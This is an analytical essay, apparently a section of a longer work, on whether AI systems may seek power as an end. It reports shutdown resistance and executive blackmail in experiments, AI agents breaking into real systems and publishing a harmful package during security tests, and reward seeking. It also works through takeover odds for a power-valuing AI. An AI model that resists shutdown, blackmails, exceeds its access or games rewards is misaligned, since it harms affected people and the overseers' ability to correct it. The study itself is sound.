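1. People will set up AI systems to complete tasks reliably and on their own.
2. This process strengthens and generalises whatever behaviour completes tasks reliably.
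3. Many tasks involve gaining power.
4. The AI will complete those tasks by gaining it.
5. Training will therefore reward the AI for gaining power again and again.
6. The circuits that training strengthens will probably favour gaining power for the AI's own sake, and not only for the user's benefit.

He concludes that the AI will probably seek power for itself when it can. In a shorter version for the AI Alignment Forum, TurnTrout claims only a "decent chance" that the sixth premise is true, which is about as much as the argument can support.

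The first five premises are fairly easy to accept. An AI that runs a business has to acquire money, and one that does research has to reserve computers. The sixth is much less certain, because gaining power for its own sake earns the same reward as gaining it for a task only where power is useful. Suppose collecting extra resources helps in nine training tasks out of ten, but in the tenth it wastes effort and lowers the score by 1%. An AI that always collects them then scores only 0.1% less, on average, than one that collects them only when they help. Training might never remove such a small flaw. But developers could add more tasks where extra resources don't help, or penalize the wasted effort more heavily.

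Turner compares the process to the way chatbots may learn flattery. People train chatbots to give answers that human raters approve of, and raters tend to approve of answers that agree with them. He hypothesizes that this training strengthens a tendency to echo the user's beliefs as well as a tendency to answer the question. If he is right, a chatbot that flatters a user who wanted honest criticism has kept a habit that no longer serves its purpose.

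Turner imagines how an AI could seek power without a secret plan or any long-term goal. In a mild case, the AI reserves a little more computing power than it needs, bargains too hard, and moves some of the money it earns for its user into an account of its own. Each of these decisions, except moving the money, could be an innocent mistake. In a dangerous case, the AI copies itself to other computers "just in case" and explains that this will help it serve the user. It might care about people and believe its own explanation.

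Turner thinks ordinary feedback would have trouble correcting this. Developers can reward an AI for its results or for its methods, but an AI that takes power temporarily to do a job may take the same steps as one that wants to keep it. Developers also cannot simply punish every step towards power, because users will often want an AI to gain power on their behalf. He therefore favours feedback that depends on what happens inside the network.

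He also makes two predictions about AI systems that act on their own, which he says should apply to systems built within three years. The first is that such systems will be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. The second is that they will seek power in situations unlike their training, in ways that do not seem part of any larger plan for getting it.

### Gwern's objection

The pseudonymous writer gwern replied to the Forum version that both predictions already seemed true, and that they described ordinary instrumental behaviour. Gwern argued that an AI that handles many kinds of tasks for many kinds of people should keep some savings and spare computing power, even if it cannot say what they are for, just as people buy insurance. Gwern also doubted that it matters whether some part of the AI "intrinsically" wants power, because reasoning about purposes has to stop somewhere.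 For example, a muscle's movement serves a purpose even though the muscle contracts whenever a nerve triggers it, without reasoning about that purpose.

Turner answered that gwern had his view backwards. He meant that the whole AI would want power, without a wider plan that called for it, and that the small parts of the network are only mechanisms. He did not mean that those parts want power while the whole AI uses them for other ends. Gwern found this answer unintelligible.

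Gwern is right that the view of power as an end and the view of power as a means can predict the same behavior. An AI that wanted power as an end would gather reserves without a definite plan, but so would a sensible agent facing an uncertain future, so observing this would not tell us which view is right. The two views differ about an AI that knows its reserves will be useless. If the computers will be wiped at midnight and the work is finished at noon, prudence gives the AI no reason to reserve more computers that afternoon.

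Even an AI that did reserve more resources might do so only out of habit. Allport's rats kept scratching after their ears had healed, but we wouldn't say they valued scratching as an end. One test would be to block the AI's usual way of getting extra resources. A habit should then fail or misfire, while an AI that wanted the resources as an end should look for another way to get them and give something up to use it. Turner's mild case, which he describes as closer to a statistical bias, could easily be a habit. His dangerous case looks more like the pursuit of an end, since the AI finds new ways to protect itself and reasons to justify them.

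### Land's stronger claim

The British philosopher Nick Land goes much further than Turner. He rejects Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could serve almost any final end. He thinks the only real purposes are the tendencies Omohundro described, such as protecting oneself and acquiring resources. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes his main reason: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, every final end began as a means and outgrew its function.

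This resembles Mill's account of money, but Land's conclusion is closer to Nietzsche's. He expects a very intelligent machine to abandon whatever goal people gave it and to pursue greater intelligence for its own sake, because machines that do so will outcompete the rest.

Pollack finds the claim about origins plausible, at least if nature is all there is. But the claim does not support Land's conclusion. Parental love may have evolved because it helped to spread genes, but a loving mother wants her child to be well. If means can turn into ends, we should expect as many different ends as there are useful things to become attached to. Power could be one of them, but the process would give us no reason to think it was the only one.

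Land's argument from competition is more serious. A machine that wants paperclips has to spend some effort on making them, while a rival that wants only to improve itself does not. But the first machine can recognise that improving itself would help, and put off making paperclips until it has won, so its disadvantage might be very small. Competition also favours whatever the environment rewards, and for now that depends partly on developers, who decide which systems to train, and customers, who decide which to use. Land could reply that people will lose this control, but then his conclusion depends on a prediction about politics and technology, not on the nature of intelligence.

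Land also imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him far more intelligent and might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land thinks that refusing the pill means trusting something more than intelligence. Gandhi could reasonably answer that he does, or ask for a few years to find a safer pill.

### Surplus keys

A small 2022 experiment shows that a trained agent can keep collecting a means to reward after it has enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues put an agent in a simulated maze with keys and chests. Each key could open only one chest. The agent was rewarded for each chest it opened, but not for picking up keys.

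During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key always helped. The researchers then reversed the ratio. In a maze with ten keys and five chests, for example, five keys would be enough to open every chest. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

Keys are a simple form of power, since they let the agent do something it otherwise could not. The agent had never been rewarded for collecting keys for their own sake, so the experiment supports the idea behind Turner's sixth premise, that training can strengthen the pursuit of a means beyond its usefulness. It is weak evidence that the agent valued keys as an end, because a simple rule such as "go to the nearest key" would explain the same behaviour. The agent had also never before been in a maze where collecting a key wasted time, and with some practice in such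 mazes it might well have learned to stop.

Researchers soon found similar errors in language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) gave the model Gopher examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown numbers before doing a sum. When they gave it sums with no unknowns, it often asked a needless question, such as what 6 was. Gopher had learned to ask for information it did not need, but few people would conclude that it wanted information for its own sake.

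### Empowerment

Other researchers had already given agents power as a final end on purpose. In *Empowerment* (2005), Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent can influence what it will later perceive:

Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's next few actions, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and I(A; S) is the number of bits of information A carries about S. If chance does not affect the results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and detect.

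In the example of the two doors, an agent on the landing with one exit can bring about one outcome, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0. On the landing with three exits, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent that wanted only empowerment would therefore prefer the second door. Agents with randomly chosen goals mostly preferred it too, but they then went through whichever exit they liked best. Anyone who wants capacity purely for its own sake has a reason never to use it up, so an agent that wanted only empowerment would wait on the landing forever if it could. Going through any exit would reduce its empowerment to zero, because it could never leave the outcome it had chosen.

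Maximising empowerment has produced some surprisingly sensible behaviour. In 2011, Tobias Jung, Polani and Peter Stone showed that a simulated pendulum controlled this way would swing itself up and balance without being rewarded for balancing, because it could reach more states from the upright position. Exact calculation is impractical in large environments, so Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende (2015) used neural networks to approximate empowerment. In *AvE*, Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) described an assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. Empowerment remains a research topic and is not the usual way to train leading AI systems, which learn to predict text and then to complete tasks.

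This research shows that a machine can have power as a final end, and that this end can be simple to state. The agents pursued power because someone had made it their objective, so they are not evidence that such a goal would arise by accident.

### Ambition learned from text

Language models learn from human writing, which includes biographies of conquerors and stories about machines that rebel. A model might therefore pick up a desire for power by imitation, even if no task rewarded it for gaining power.

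Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that an AI could seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, rather than because it has reasoned about what power is good for. He compared this to the way a person may enjoy playing the evil mastermind and care little about what the scheme achieves. He also worried that science fiction could shape a model's expectations about how an AI behaves.

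*The Persona Selection Model* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which a model first learns to play many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. This helps explain why a version of Anthropic's model Claude that researchers trained to cheat on programming tasks also started to express a desire for world domination. On this account, the cheating suggested that the assistant was the kind of character who would want such things. This wider change did not occur when the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating during training.

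The result also matters for Turner's argument. The model practised the same acts in both cases but learned different things about its own character, so the acts that training rewards do not by themselves determine the resulting motive. An AI that gains money because its user asked it to might mainly learn to do what users ask.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training Claude on stories in which AIs behave well reduced its misbehaviour in tests. This supports the imitation theory only indirectly, because good stories could improve a model's conduct even if bad ones had not caused the original problem.

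A model that imitates an ambitious character might want power as an end only while it is playing that character, so if models learn ambition from stories, it should appear mostly in scenes like the ones in those stories, such as a confrontation with an engineer who plans to delete the AI. If they learn it from tasks they were rewarded for, it should also appear in routine work, where a model might make a few unnecessary reservations on a computing cluster.

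### Experiments with shutdown

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave language models simple maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its machine would shut down if it asked for the next problem. The model could let this happen or interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered, and did so in up to 97% of runs even when explicitly told not to.

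Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had examined an earlier version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They thought the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro plainly that allowing the shutdown came first, it stopped resisting. The same change worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

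Palisade's later tests with clearer instructions show that ambiguity cannot explain every case of resistance to shutdown. But resistance varied widely with the wording of the prompt and even with where the instruction appeared in it, which would be strange if the models had a strong and settled wish to survive. Most of the results fit better with something like an exaggerated eagerness to finish the task.

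Whichever explanation is right, the models still had problems to solve, and staying on was useful for solving them, as it was for Russell's coffee robot. The experiment would be more informative about final ends if the shutdown notice came after the last answer. Some models resisted more when told they would never run again, which points to something beyond the task. The unfinished problems give little reason for the extra resistance, but a model imitating a character in danger might well respond that way.

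*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, came closer to testing models in a situation where survival was not useful to their goals. They placed 16 models in a fictional company, where each read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. In one variation, each model read that its replacement would pursue the same goal, so the goal no longer gave it a reason to stay. Some models still blackmailed the executive.

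That is some of the better evidence that a model may protect its position when doing so serves no assigned goal. It isn't strong evidence that the model wants its position as an end, because the model could doubt that its replacement would do the job as well. The scene is also one in which a character the model was imitating would fight back. A wish to survive is also narrower than a wish for power, since an AI could want to keep existing without wanting to control anything else.

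### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, AI models gained access to real computer systems without permission, which is more worrying than anything they did to fictional companies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models did this during security exercises. Each model had to retrieve a piece of secret data, the "flag", from a simulated target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

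Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. During a long run, it looked for money and accounts it could use, published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept stating that everything was simulated. When the investigators edited the record to make it more obvious that the systems were real, it still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

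Mythos 5 acquired power, in the form of access and credentials, but it did so to find the flag. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had a goal beyond the assigned exercise, cooperated with other AIs or tried to avoid oversight. Another model broke into outside accounts and stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that they were real. An AI that valued access for its own sake would have had little reason to stop. This is only modest evidence, because when the investigators restarted that model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack.

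The investigators also built simulated exercises to compare models. In one that could only be solved by leaving the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. They also recreated an attack that another developer's system had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models they tested carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. Training evidently affects how far a model will go to complete a task. In all these exercises, though, the models still had the task of finding a flag.

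Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute's researchers then studied the model in simulated versions of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that it often attacked people even when, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm them. They found similar results in models from other companies.

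These incidents closely fit the argument that power is useful as a means. The models had narrow goals, gave too little weight to the people in their way, and took what they needed. The incidents do not fit Turner's second prediction, which concerns power that serves no wider plan. But the exercises could hardly have revealed a desire for power of that kind, because a model that is still looking for a flag can always use more access. A better test would give the model the flag, leave further access available, and record whether the model took it.

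A model's own account of its motives is also limited evidence. Anthropic at first accepted that its models had attacked real systems because the models believed the systems were simulated, but later withdrew that judgement as too confident. Its finding that the models had no further goals rests on better evidence, including their actions and internal activity, but it is still a developer's assessment of its own products. The independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate the four cases.

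Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that it is "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without its developers noticing. A strong, constant desire for power would presumably be misalignment of this kind. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken the evidence from good behaviour in tests.

### Reward as an end

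The clearest recent evidence that training can turn a means into something like an end concerns reward. Developers use reward to strengthen good work and do not intend the model to care about reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model had come to care about it. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one action and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which action it took. Later versions more often did what the grader favored.

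Pleasing a grader differs from seeking power, and the models had no chance to gain power in the experiment. A model that cared about reward might seek control over its grader, but only as a means to reward. The result still makes Turner's sixth premise more plausible, because a disposition grew during training that served the training process and not the people it was meant to serve.

Researchers could also use the method to study power. They could teach one copy of a model that spare resources will remain available for later tasks, and another copy that these resources will disappear when the present task ends. If the second copy gathered nearly as many resources as the first, and gave up some of its score to do so, that would be fairly good evidence that it valued them for more than their use.

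In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues give a mathematical account of why such traits spread. They predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. If developers divide a fixed amount of practice evenly among a hundred environments, a strategy that works in only one gets a hundredth of the practice, while a strategy that works in all of them is practised throughout.

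Gaining power is another strategy that works in many environments, so the same reasoning may apply to it. That would support Turner's second premise and give some reason to worry as training becomes broader. But the model might learn to seek power only when it helps, rather than always. Varied training could also include many tasks in which extra resources are useless or harmful, and a model that learned to recognize those tasks would do better overall.

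### What changes if power is an end

Short tasks with clear endings would be a weaker safeguard against an AI that wanted power as an end as well as a means. After finishing a task, the AI would no longer need power to complete it, but it would still want power for its own sake and might even have more time to gather resources.

The two kinds of AI should also use their resources differently. An AI that values money and computing power only as means to a goal should use them up as its deadline approaches, because anything left over is wasted. One that values them in themselves would keep some even if doing so hindered the goal, much as the empowerment agent stays on its landing.

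Bargaining would also become harder. Suppose an AI values fully achieving its other goals at 10, and people offer to satisfy them all, with certainty, if it stays under their control. An AI that wants power only as a means should accept the offer, however good its chances of seizing control, because power could not bring it more than 10. Now suppose it also values having control at 2. If a takeover had probability *p* of success, and failure brought nothing, the attempt would be worth 12*p*. The AI would then refuse the offer if *p* exceeded five-sixths, or about 83%, even though accepting would satisfy all its other goals.

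A weak desire for power makes little difference when the AI has little chance of success, so keeping that chance low would protect people from both kinds of AI. People could also include some power in the bargain, though whether that worked would depend on what the AI wanted. An AI that liked overcoming resistance, as in Reginster's reading of Nietzsche, might be content with hard mathematics problems or strong chess opponents, which people could easily provide. One that wanted its capacities to keep growing would eventually want more than any fixed allowance. If it wanted control over people, they could give it that only by giving up control themselves.
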